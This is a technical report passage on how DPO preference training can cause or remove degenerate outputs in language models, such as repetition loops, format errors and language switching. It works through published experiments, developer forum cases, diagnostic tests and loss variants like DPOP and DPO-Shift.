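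A program can sometimes still use an answer that contains extra words. On a test of Hong Kong law, 29 of the 30B model's 84 answers did not start with an option letter, and its score fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, or from 75 correct answers to 65. Only 55 answers started with a letter, so the scorer must have marked at least ten of the others correct. The researchers ran DPO only once on each model, so they could not measure how much these results vary between runs.

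### A separate DPO phase for format

In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team at Ant Group reports that ordinary DPO also left formatting problems in its Ling models. After SFT and DPO, their answers were not always clearly organised and did not always follow formatting instructions. The team added a DPO phase using pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different formatting. It masked everything except the formatting so that the loss would not lower the probability of valid reasoning in the rejected answer.

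This is the opposite of Meta's masking, but the two choices are compatible. Meta masked special tokens that appear in both answers and so don't help distinguish the better one. In the Ling pairs, the answers differ only in their formatting.

The team tested the model after each phase on benchmarks with specific formatting requirements:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After the format phase |
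|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

The format phase improved every score, but most gains were small. The largest was 6.6 points on GaoKao. The GaoKao percentages are consistent with a test of 91 questions, in which case the gain would be six more correct answers.

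Five of the seven scores in the table rose between SFT and DPO, and the other two fell by less than a point, so the table does not show that the earlier DPO phases damaged the formatting. It does not rule this out either, because the scores depend on both the answer and its format, and better mathematics could have hidden worse formatting. It is safer to conclude that pairs selected for general quality did not teach the required format well enough.

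### Does DPO make JSON less valid?

Published parse rates for the same model before and after DPO are hard to find, and the nearest figures do not show what DPO changed. Cheng and colleagues tested their 30B model on writing and converting JSON and similar formats after a first round of reinforcement learning. It passed 78.1% of the time with English prompts and 76.9% with Cantonese ones. Meta removed about 30% of one set of synthetic tool-use examples because the calls would not run or had other formatting problems.

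The common practice of enforcing a format during generation can also hide the problem. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes tools that block any token that would violate the required JSON schema. With such a tool, a finished output parses even if training has made the model less reliable at placing brackets. The tool may not stop the model from repeating itself, though, because a JSON string can be any length unless the schema limits it.

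The survey points to reinforcement learning for training models to follow a schema. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025), for instance, gives a reward of 1 if the output correctly uses the tags around the reasoning and the answer, and 0 otherwise. That reward checks a whole generated output, whereas DPO compares the probabilities of two fixed answers and never checks whether new output parses.

A direct test would give the SFT and DPO versions of one model the same prompts and sampling settings, with no tokens blocked. It would count outputs with broken syntax separately from outputs that never finished. If the conflict over shared tokens causes the errors, the new ones should cluster at commas, closing brackets and end markers, where more than one token could be valid, and should be rare after a field name, where only a colon is valid.

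## If DPO causes these failures, why is it also used to remove them?

Several teams have used DPO to stop models repeating themselves or slipping into the wrong language, although other DPO runs have made these faults worse. These results are compatible because the teams removing a fault used rejected answers that show it, usually in a form that the model is prone to produce. In most preference data, the rejected answer is readable text that a judge liked less than the chosen answer.

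This changes which tokens the loss pushes down. Once a model is repeating itself, it gives the next repeat a high probability, so a rejected answer that contains the loop consists largely of likely tokens. The squeezing effect, by contrast, arises when training pushes down unlikely tokens.

### Pushing down the most likely token

Take again the model that is completing "Simmer until the sauce is", and suppose that "thick", its favourite, is now the rejected token. A step of size 2 lowers the logit of "thick" by 0.8 and raises those of "smooth", "glossy" and "brown" by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the result, and what happens if training keeps pushing:

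| | thick | smooth | glossy | brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After one push against "thick" | 0.314 | 0.480 | 0.142 | 0.064 |
| After a second push | 0.050 | 0.786 | 0.119 | 0.046 |
| After a third push | 0.002 | 0.948 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

The first push spreads the probability out. All three alternatives gain, and the highest probability in the row drops from 0.600 to 0.480.

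When a small step pushes down the most likely token, every other token becomes more likely. Under the rule given earlier, another token gains if its probability plus that of the rejected token exceeds S, the sum of the squared probabilities. S is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the rejected token is the most likely one, its probability is therefore at least S, and adding any other token's probability brings the total above S.

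By the second push, "smooth" has become the most likely word, so pushing further against "thick" squeezes probability towards "smooth". "Glossy" loses part of what it had gained, and "brown" drops below its starting value. A DPO run against a loop can therefore go on too long, and the weight in the DPO gradient may shrink too slowly to prevent this. Liquid AI observed that long training often created new loops, which fits this pattern, although squeezing may not have been the cause.

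Moving a little probability from the repeated token to an alternative can be enough to end a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it, which compounds with every token. Many systems sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the next repeat has a probability of 0.95, it is the only token in that set, and the model cannot leave the loop. Suppose training lowers the repeat to 0.85 and an alternative has 0.10. Both tokens are then in the set, and the sampler picks the repeat 89% of the time. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of 50 more repeated tokens in a row would be about 0.4%.

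DPO's direct push against a repeated token is weakest when the model already gives that token a high probability. A step of size 2 lowers the logit by 0.8 for a token with probability 0.60, but by only 0.04 for one with probability 0.98. Repeats become more probable as a loop continues, so most of the direct push falls on the first few.

Those first few tokens strongly affect whether a text degenerates. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts, found where each loop began and replaced two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. With random sampling, the share of degenerate texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. When the model always took its most likely token, the share fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

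### Training against a model's own loops

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used DPO to try to remove repetition from two models, with 7 billion and 29 billion parameters. They searched an archive of their models' answers for passages repeated many times and loops that ran to the maximum length. They used the answers containing these as the rejected answers, and loop-free answers from their own models to the same requests as the chosen ones.

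This gave about 40,000 pairs. A filter then kept only those in which both answers were about as predictable to the model as its own output, which left about 7,000 pairs for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger. The filter would have removed most rejected answers full of unlikely tokens, the kind that cause squeezing.

Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, worked on a model that describes the code of a financial transaction system. It got stuck in three types of loop: restating one business rule, listing one method name over and over, or ending the code for a diagram with an endless run of "endif". The last is also a syntax error, since each "endif" should close an open "if". The team built rejected answers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats and trained for three epochs, which took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each type of loop.

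| Model and fault | Test cases | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, endless loops | not stated | 2.19% | 0.42% |
| 7B model, repeated passages | not stated | 11.7% | 3.55% |
| 29B model, endless loops | not stated | 9.41% | 2.42% |
| 29B model, repeated passages | not stated | 20.43% | 8.71% |
| Code model, repeated rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Code model, repeated method names | 25 | 60% | 2% |
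| Code model, repeated "endif" | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The first four rows come from requests that Kutalev and Markoff selected because their models tended to loop on them, so the rates would be lower in everyday use. The larger model still repeated passages in almost 9% of its answers.

The zeros in the code model's rows are less certain than they look, because a model that still looped 10% of the time would produce no loops in 28 cases about once in 20 attempts. The 2% may be an average over several runs, since one failure in 25 cases is 4%. For repeated rules, the starting rate varied from 4 cases out of 30 in one run to 9 in another. But the falls from 60% and 45% are too large to be chance.

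The training pairs may have taught the code model to write shorter descriptions as well as to avoid loops. In the published example for method names, the rejected answer matches the chosen one until it starts repeating. In the example for business rules, the rejected answer also goes into much more detail than the chosen one before it loops. A model trained on pairs like this could loop less simply because its descriptions are shorter.

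Wang and colleagues also removed the loops without retraining. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in parallel, and stopped the search once five were complete. None of 20 batch runs got stuck in a loop, compared with 17 of 22 when the model always took its most likely token. Before DPO, the model must therefore have given loop-free answers a reasonable probability, so DPO may not have had to change it much.

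*DharmaOCR* (2026) describes a similar use of DPO in optical character recognition, which turns images of documents into text. After SFT, models could still produce degenerate output that more SFT did not reliably remove, which was the main reason for adding DPO. The developers ran four fine-tuned models on each document, compared five responses per document in every possible pairing, and filtered the pairs to avoid conflicting updates.

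### Correcting the tokens where the fault begins

A language switch begins at one token, but DPO changes the probability of the whole answer. Choo and colleagues argue that this suppresses valid text around the error. They propose token-level policy optimisation (TLPO) instead, which trains only at the token where the switch begins.

The model first writes an answer. If the answer contains text in the wrong language, TLPO goes back to the first wrong token and takes the 16 most likely candidates for that position. It continues each candidate for three more tokens to check for wrong-language text. It then lowers the probability of the candidates that produced such text and raises that of the others, weighting each candidate in proportion to its current probability. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

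Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and only the first is in the wrong language. TLPO's formula gives them weights of −0.5, +0.3125, +0.125 and +0.0625, which are proportional to the logit changes of −0.8, +0.5, +0.2 and +0.1 in the sauce example. With a single wrong candidate, TLPO's basic step therefore pushes against a likely token in the same way, but without pushing on the rest of the answer.

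The researchers compared TLPO with SFT, DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a variant that combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model. They trained four models for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The pass rate below is the share of answers with no words in the wrong language, averaged over five benchmarks. In one setting they allowed English words, which are common in technical text, and in the other they counted them as errors. Accuracy is the average over ten tests of general ability.

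| Training | Pass rate, English allowed | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| SFT | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

With English allowed, DPO cut the share of failing answers from 3.3% to 1.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. TLPO cut the share to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. SFT removed almost as many failures as TLPO but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

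SFT looks much worse when English counts as an error, but the comparison may be unfair. Its accuracy is identical in the two settings, which suggests the researchers scored the same SFT model twice. If so, its training probably did not treat English words as errors.

DPO looks worse when measured by the share of wrong-language words. On a benchmark with prompts in the language of the desired answer, and with English counted as an error, DPO raised the share of clean answers from 83.48% to 87.91%, but it also raised wrong-language words from 0.35% to 4.08% of all words. The answers that still failed probably contained far more wrong-language text, for example because the model stayed in the wrong language for whole passages. ORPO had a similar effect, while TLPO reduced both the share of failing answers and the share of wrong-language words.

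Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to repetition in pruned models, from which developers have removed some parameters to save computation. Pruning a Llama model by width raised its looping rate under random sampling from 5.9% to 12.4%, even after fine-tuning.

The RePAIR method cuts a looping text just before the loop begins and has the unpruned model write a better continuation from that point. Training then raises the probability of the better continuation relative to that of the loop until their average log probabilities per token differ by a fixed margin.

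In 100-token continuations of 1,000 WikiText passages, the four-gram repetition rate was 9.68% after ordinary next-token training (the baseline), 6.53% with DPO and 5.53% with RePAIR. The original human text had a rate of 1.10%. RePAIR made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 23.72, compared with 23.29 for DPO and 23.05 for the baseline.

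DPO achieved about three quarters of RePAIR's reduction. The difference does not necessarily come from where the training starts, because RePAIR also averages over tokens and stops at a fixed margin, and standard DPO does neither.

### When the treatment does harm

The clearest damage occurred in an unusual model that writes one byte at a time. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted it from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and found repetition in 46% of its answers. After fine-tuning it on style, they sampled 61,600 answers and classed 11.9% as bad, mostly because of repetition or excessive length. They then trained the model on pairs of clean answers and the most repetitive ones, using a variant of DPO that divides log probabilities by answer length and includes an NLL term.

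Training on 4,460 pairs cut the share of bad answers to 7.7%, but the model's score on 300 school mathematics problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. Its average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, even though the chosen answer was the shorter one in 99% of the pairs. When the team fine-tuned the model on short, correct answers before running DPO, the mathematics score was 92.7%.

In a third round, the share of bad answers fell to 0.2%, but the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Of 252 answers with a reasoning section, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The team blames its rule for choosing pairs, which favoured the shortest good answer and so tended to select answers without reasoning. It later changed the rule so that the two answers in a pair would differ only in whether they had the fault.

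In another attempt, 28 training steps on just 218 pairs made repetition more common. The preference accuracy was 0.375, so on most pairs the rejected answer had gained more probability than the chosen one. Because this run didn't learn the preference in its training data, it is poor evidence that suppressing loops creates new ones. The team has deleted the weights of all these models, so nobody can examine them further.

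### What the successes imply for ordinary preference data

The successful runs are evidence that comparing two answers does not inevitably lead to degenerate text. They do not show that DPO on ordinary preference pairs is safe, because those pairs may contain few or no loops.

Suppose a model loops in 2% of its answers, and a developer samples two answers to each prompt. About 4% of the pairs will contain exactly one looping answer, which a competent judge will reject. Those pairs train the model not to loop, while nearly all the others lower the probability of readable text. If the answers come from other models, the pairs may not contain this model's typical loops.

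In the therapy-dialogue experiment by Lai and colleagues, the rejected replies were readable but agreed with a child's mistake. DPO taught the model to stop agreeing, but its repetition rate rose. Pairs that target a specific failure can also have narrow benefits. The format-only pairs at Ant Group improved formatting, and the language pairs used by Oh and colleagues helped on short prompts but not on longer prompts of a kind not in the training data.

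Kutalev and Markoff also trained their 7B model on ordinary preferences. After training on about 200,000 pairs that did not resemble its own output, the model won 57% of side-by-side comparisons with the SFT model but got worse at some types of task. After training on about 11,000 pairs of its own answers, it won 64% and did not get worse at any of the ten types. They report no repetition rates for these runs, so the results don't show whether ordinary preferences made the model loop more or less.

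A model that has stopped looping may still be able to loop. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that SFT substantially alters the internal patterns linked to repetition, while reward-based training mostly leaves them in place and changes how often or how strongly the model uses them. If DPO works the same way, later training on other data could bring the loops back.

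## How much is due to data, settings and software?

Developers who run into degenerate output usually have one broken model and several possible causes: the preference pairs, the training settings, the code and DPO itself. A well-known post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows how hard it is to tell which is responsible. BramVanroy (2024), a developer, asked for help with a DPO run that used answers from GPT-4-turbo as the chosen ones and answers from a weaker model as the rejected ones. The statistics looked almost perfect, with a training loss of 0.021, a validation loss of 0.013 and a preference accuracy of 0.995. In use, though, the model often broke down after one or two tokens and then wrote `/*****/` over and over.

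Other developers suggested several causes:

- The pairs were too easy to tell apart. If the first few tokens reveal which model wrote an answer, training could widen the margin there and neglect the rest.
- Training went on too long. One commenter had seen similar output from Mistral 7B after too many epochs (passes through the data).
- Beta was wrong. The same commenter had also seen the fault with beta above 0.5. Another recommended a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which means a higher beta.
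- The code had parsed the data wrongly. If a piece of markup had slipped into every chosen answer, DPO would have made it more likely.

The settings make two of these suggestions less likely. BramVanroy had trained the Mistral-based model for one epoch at a beta of 0.01. The settings matched a published recipe for Zephyr, another Mistral-based model, except that the maximum length was 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024.

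He then cut the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, dropped one of his two datasets and lowered the maximum length to 2,048. At first he thought this had worked, but some prompts still produced the same string. Because he made all three changes at once, he could not have identified the cause even if the problem had disappeared.

The low loss was itself a warning sign, because at a beta of 0.01, an average loss of 0.013 requires an average margin of at least 434. The chosen-to-rejected ratio had therefore typically grown by a factor of about 10¹⁸⁸. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 43 would have given the same loss.

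This also means that easy openings are an incomplete explanation. One or two tokens are very unlikely to produce a margin of 434 on their own. Even if the first token had contributed 20 of that, the gradient weight would only have dropped from 0.5 to 0.45, so training would have kept changing the probabilities of the remaining tokens in both answers.

### Is a high or a low beta the danger?

A second report concerns T5, a family of models that turn an input text into an output text. A forum user trained one to label sentences a, b, c or d by how often they contained the word "the". The model gave a single label after ordinary fine-tuning, but after DPO it often repeated the label, as in "a a a a a a", and more training made this worse. The posted script used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the rate in the Mistral run. The repetition may have occurred because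 raising the probability of "a" as the first token also raised it as the second, where it competes with the end-of-sequence token.

The third comes from a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong, under the post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*. A participant used DPO to teach a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to talk like a pirate. A smaller Llama model wrote both answers in each pair. At first the Qwen3 model did not learn the style. Lowering beta worked better than training for longer at a higher learning rate, although the pirate speech was still inconsistent. Lowering beta also damaged the model's answers to ordinary instructions and, slightly, to mathematics problems. Some outputs were endless asterisks and brackets.

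All three reports are anecdotes about uncontrolled runs, and none gives a failure rate. They also conflict on beta. In the pirate experiment, a low beta appeared to be the danger, whereas the commenter on the Mistral run pointed to a high one, and the T5 model failed at the usual value.

The loss gives a clearer reason to worry about low values. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, measure how far a preference loss keeps pushing before its gradient weight falls to about 1% of its starting value. For DPO, this happens at a margin of about 5/β for the whole answer. They call the same figure per token the loss's "demand". For answers of 182 tokens, the average in their data, it works out as follows:

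| Beta | Margin at which the push has nearly stopped | Margin per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 2.7 |

A higher beta makes the first gradients larger, because beta multiplies the whole gradient. With plain gradient descent, the first step at a beta of 0.5 would be 50 times as large as at 0.01. But common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradients, which removes most of this difference. So the commenter's observation may have had another cause, such as the learning rate, which he did not give.

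In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) describe beta as a coarse tool because high values impair learning and low values let the logits move far from those of the reference model. Even at the usual beta of 0.1, Gemma-3-12B's writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100 when they used DPO to stop it overusing certain phrases. That experiment trained the model against the tokens it was most likely to produce, which requires large changes.

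Small changes to beta around its usual value seem to matter little. Xu and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The average reward on a dialogue task was 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597 respectively, and the pass rate on programming problems stayed between 12.0% and 12.6%.

### The same string from a different loss

Li and colleagues also produced the string `/*****/` from Mistral-7B-v0.3 under controlled conditions. After they trained the model to rank lists of answers about driving, every sampled answer was degenerate. Unlike DPO, their main loss averages log probability over an answer's tokens and has no reference model. At their usual beta of 0.12, its demand is about 42 per token.

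Researchers traced the collapse to a vector that training adds to the model's internal state at nearly every position, in chosen and rejected answers alike. In four collapsed models, this shared shift lowered the log probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the margin between them by less than 3. Because the loss depends on that margin, it did little to stop the shift from growing. The shift also raises the logit of any token whose unembedding vector points in the same direction, and eventually one such token has the highest logit. Rare tokens with long unembedding vectors are especially likely to be affected. Adding the shift to a copy of the model from before this training made it collapse too, but adding random vectors of the same length did not.

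In the driving experiments, most of the tokens that took over never appeared in the training text, which weakens the parsing theory of the Mistral run. A commenter on the original report had also seen `/*****/` from another Mistral-based model, MistralTrix-v1. The string may come more from Mistral's unembeddings than from the training data.

The Mistral run and the Llama-2-7B run with the per-token loss may have collapsed for different reasons. When Llama-2-7B was trained on the same pairs, 99% of its samples were degenerate with the per-token loss, but only 3% were with DPO at a beta of 0.1. Even lowering DPO's beta to 0.0003 did not make the shared shift strong enough for one token to take over. When the model always picked its most likely token, at most 37% of its answers repeated themselves after DPO, compared with 27% before training. If a low beta caused the Mistral collapse, something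 else probably contributed too.

### Learning rate and epochs

Li and colleagues found that, with their per-token loss, the timing of the collapse depended on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Two runs that updated every parameter of Llama-2-7B both collapsed when this sum reached about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, although one used twice the learning rate of the other. The researchers then predicted that a third run with a shorter schedule would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it collapsed at step 250.

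If DPO behaves similarly, a lower learning rate delays the failure without removing its cause. That would fit the Mistral run, which partly improved with a fifth of the original learning rate, and the T5 model, which got worse with more steps.

But long training does not always cause degenerate outputs, and the effect of the number of epochs also depends on the loss, the learning rate and the preference pairs. Li and colleagues ran DPO for nine epochs at a beta of 0.1, and only 1% of samples were degenerate. Wang and colleagues trained their code model against its own loops for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the original rate in the Mistral run, and repetition nearly disappeared.

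### When the pairs are far from the model

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach, after fitting a reward model to the pairs, also minimises the DPO loss. Some policies that PPO cannot reach minimise it too, including ones that favour answers outside the data, as their three-answer example showed. Their toy network drifted towards such a policy, but the theorem does not establish how often this happens in training.

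They then tested whether reducing the distance between the model and the data would help. They took a Llama-2-7B model trained on general instructions and used DPO to make it safer, with answers from another source. To reduce the distance, they either ran SFT on safe answers from the preference data first, or sampled new answers from the resulting model and used a reward model to judge them.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
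|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
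| PPO after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Both approaches made the model safer, but training on its own answers did not make it more helpful. The scores in the table measure the content of the answers, so a degenerate answer could count as safe.

The programming experiments are closer to the failures this report covers. When DPO started from a CodeLlama-13B model without SFT on programming problems, the resulting model passed 0.24% of the tests, compared with 12.8% when it started from the SFT version. With PPO, the two results were much closer, at 13.8% and 15.1%.

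On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%. After one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. The settings were not extreme, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. An iterative version of DPO, which used new answers from the model, solved 3.2%. Because the new answers recovered only a small part of the loss, a mismatch between the dataset and the model's own answers cannot be the whole explanation.

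### When the model cannot fit every preference

DPO's derivation assumes that a model can set the probability of each answer independently, but in real models the same parameters affect the probabilities of all answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, because of this, the number of comparisons of each kind can determine whether DPO improves a model or makes it worse.

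The example has three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter, θ. The model gives the answers probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1, so it can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. The model starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely.

If nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to fit them, and the second answer, which is the best, becomes less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and the second, θ falls and the model improves. The table shows the two limiting cases at a beta of 2:

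| Comparisons in the data | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Only first against third | 0.507 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.88 |
| Only first against second | 0.254 | 0.419 | 0.327 | 1.09 |

The raters make no systematic errors here, the data are unlimited and the optimiser finds the exact minimum, so more data of the same kind would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ in both cases, because it weighs all three rewards together. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work, Gopalan says there is no general way to predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or bad outcome.

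The argument explains how data and objective can combine to cause failure, but it applies only loosely to degenerate text. A model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than one with a single parameter. The analysis also assumes a beta high enough to keep the model near its reference, whereas a model that writes only asterisks has moved far from it. In the paper's test, DPO on general preference data raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy on an exam benchmark from 25.4% to 27.1%, but lowered its score on history questions from 38.1% to 32.6%.

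### Software faults that look the same

Some mistakes in training code could produce the same symptoms. None of the three anecdotes includes the tokenised pairs, so a software fault remains possible in each. The explanations below are based on how training code works, not on measured failure rates.

A chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. If the training code uses one template and the program that runs the model uses another, every prompt arrives in a format the model wasn't trained on. The model may continue the user's message, print stray markers or fail to stop. Preference accuracy still looks good, because the validation pairs pass through the same code as the training pairs.

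**The end-of-sequence token.** Training code pads the answers in a batch to equal length and leaves the padding out of the loss. Many developers use the end-of-sequence token as padding. If the code then ignores every copy of that token, it also ignores the real one at the end of each answer, so no preference pair directly trains the model to stop. This need not hurt a model that already stops reliably, and Meta masked its termination tokens on purpose. It is more serious if the SFT code had the same fault, because the model may never have learned to stop.

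**Truncation** can teach the model to keep writing when it should stop. Suppose the code cuts every answer at 1,024 tokens, and a pair has a chosen answer of 1,200 tokens and a rejected one of 600. Only the rejected answer keeps its end-of-sequence token, so the loss only lowers that token's probability. A long JSON answer loses its closing brackets in the same way. Truncation is an unlikely cause in the Mistral run under its original limit of 8,192 tokens. The later limit of 2,048 included up to 1,152 tokens for the prompt, which could leave only 896 for the answer.

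Correct code can still pass on an unintended pattern in the data, such as the preference for longer answers in the CantoneseLLM v2 pairs.

### Tests that separate the causes

*DharmaOCR* concludes from earlier research that text degeneration has no single root cause, so a developer may need to test for several. It makes sense to start with checks that need no training, then change one thing at a time.

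Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only the chosen answers in the driving data, which kept half of the data but removed the comparison with rejected answers. A shared shift still developed, but no token came to dominate, so the collapse in that setting needed the ranking loss.

| Test | How to read the result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the tokenised pairs back into text and check which tokens count in the loss | Stray markup, cut answers or missing end tokens point to the code | Inference, prompted by the parsing theory |
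| Check that the loss starts at 0.693 | Another value suggests that the model and its reference differ at the start | Inference from the DPO formula |
| Run the SFT model with the same template and sampling settings | If it fails too, DPO is not the only cause | The T5 user made this comparison |
| Train on the chosen answers alone for the same number of steps | If the fault appears, the comparison with rejected answers is not necessary for it | Li and colleagues |
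| Train on a public preference dataset | If the fault disappears, suspect the original data | A reply to BramVanroy |
| Train a different base model on the same pairs | If the fault disappears, the base model contributes to it | A reply to BramVanroy |
| Begin each rejected answer with part of the chosen one | If the fault disappears, easy openings contributed | A reply to BramVanroy, who did not try it |
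| Vary beta with the learning rate and steps fixed | A fault only at low values suggests that the model moved too far | Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues varied beta; the reading is inference |
| Replace the pairs with the model's own answers | An improvement points to the distance between data and model | Xu and colleagues |
| Measure which tokens the shared shift favours at saved checkpoints | One token gaining across unrelated prompts warns of a collapse | Li and colleagues, who saw this early in seven of nine model families |

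## Which changes to training prevent these failures, and what do they cost?

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. Some remedies change the loss or the model that DPO starts from. They reward or protect the chosen answer, weaken the penalty on the rejected one or, in one case, hold their combined probability steady. Other remedies change which pairs or tokens the loss is computed on, by filtering pairs by CHES score, masking formatting tokens or sampling pairs from the model itself.

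### Rewarding or protecting the chosen answer

The simplest remedy adds a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

loss = −log σ(β m) − α · log π(y⁺)

The number α sets the term's weight. Pang and colleagues (2024) used the combination in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, and Meta set α to 0.2 when training Llama 3.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), from *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues (2024), subtracts a penalty from the margin instead:

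loss = −log σ( β · [ m − λ · max(0, log(ref(y⁺)/π(y⁺))) ] )

The penalty is zero unless the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model.

The table gives both losses for the two policies from the first section and for a new one, policy C. Policy C leaves the probability of the chosen answer at 0.30, cuts that of the rejected answer from 0.20 to 0.005, and moves the difference to answers that nobody rated. Beta is 0.1 throughout.

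| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO | DPO with NLL, α = 0.2 | DPOP, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.934 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.526 | 1.088 | 0.935 |
| Policy B | 0.50 | 0.00833 | 0.526 | 0.664 | 0.526 |
| Policy C | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.526 | 0.766 | 0.526 |

The NLL term and DPOP both rank policy A below the untrained reference. Only the NLL term separates B from C, because DPOP's penalty falls to zero once the chosen answer is back at its starting probability. A toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* had the same result. DPOP stopped the chosen answers from losing probability, but on one prompt the chosen answer's probability barely changed, and some answers outside the data still became more likely.

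The NLL term can make the model overfit the chosen answers, because its push on them never weakens. At a beta of 0.1, DPO pushes the chosen answer up with a coefficient that starts at 0.05 and then shrinks. An NLL weight of 1 adds 1 throughout training, 20 times DPO's starting coefficient, so the run turns into SFT on the chosen answers. In *Rethinking DPO*'s loss maps for a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 behave much like plain DPO, a weight of 1 works well, and a weight of 10 drives the model far from its reference.

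Two teams that both report an NLL weight of 1 may have trained very differently if one team's code sums the NLL over all tokens and the other's averages it. The comparison above assumes a sum. With an average over a 200-token answer, a weight of 1 amounts to only 0.005 per token, a tenth of DPO's starting coefficient.

### Weakening the push against the rejected answer

DPO-Shift leaves the chosen answer's term alone and shrinks the rejected answer's. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected term by a factor f, usually a little below 1:

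loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − f · log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)) ] )

The small-step formula of Yuan and colleagues shows what this buys. Take the earlier example in which the squared gradient lengths are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. One small step then changes the log probabilities as follows, in units of c:

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
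| 1 (plain DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.80 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.20 | +2.20 |
| 0.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

A lower factor protects the chosen answer but slows the growth of the margin, and at 0.5 even the rejected answer becomes more likely. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds when the inner product is positive. They found the product positive in 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they measured, using a Llama 3-8B model after SFT.

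The gains in quality were small and uneven. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o scored out of ten, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with plain DPO and Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88. Of ten fixed factors between 0.5 and 0.95, three beat plain DPO on Llama (0.8, 0.85 and 0.9). None beat it on Qwen, though 0.95 tied. At 0.5, both models scored about 6.1. Raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 during training gave Qwen its best score, 7.04, but Llama only matched its plain DPO score.

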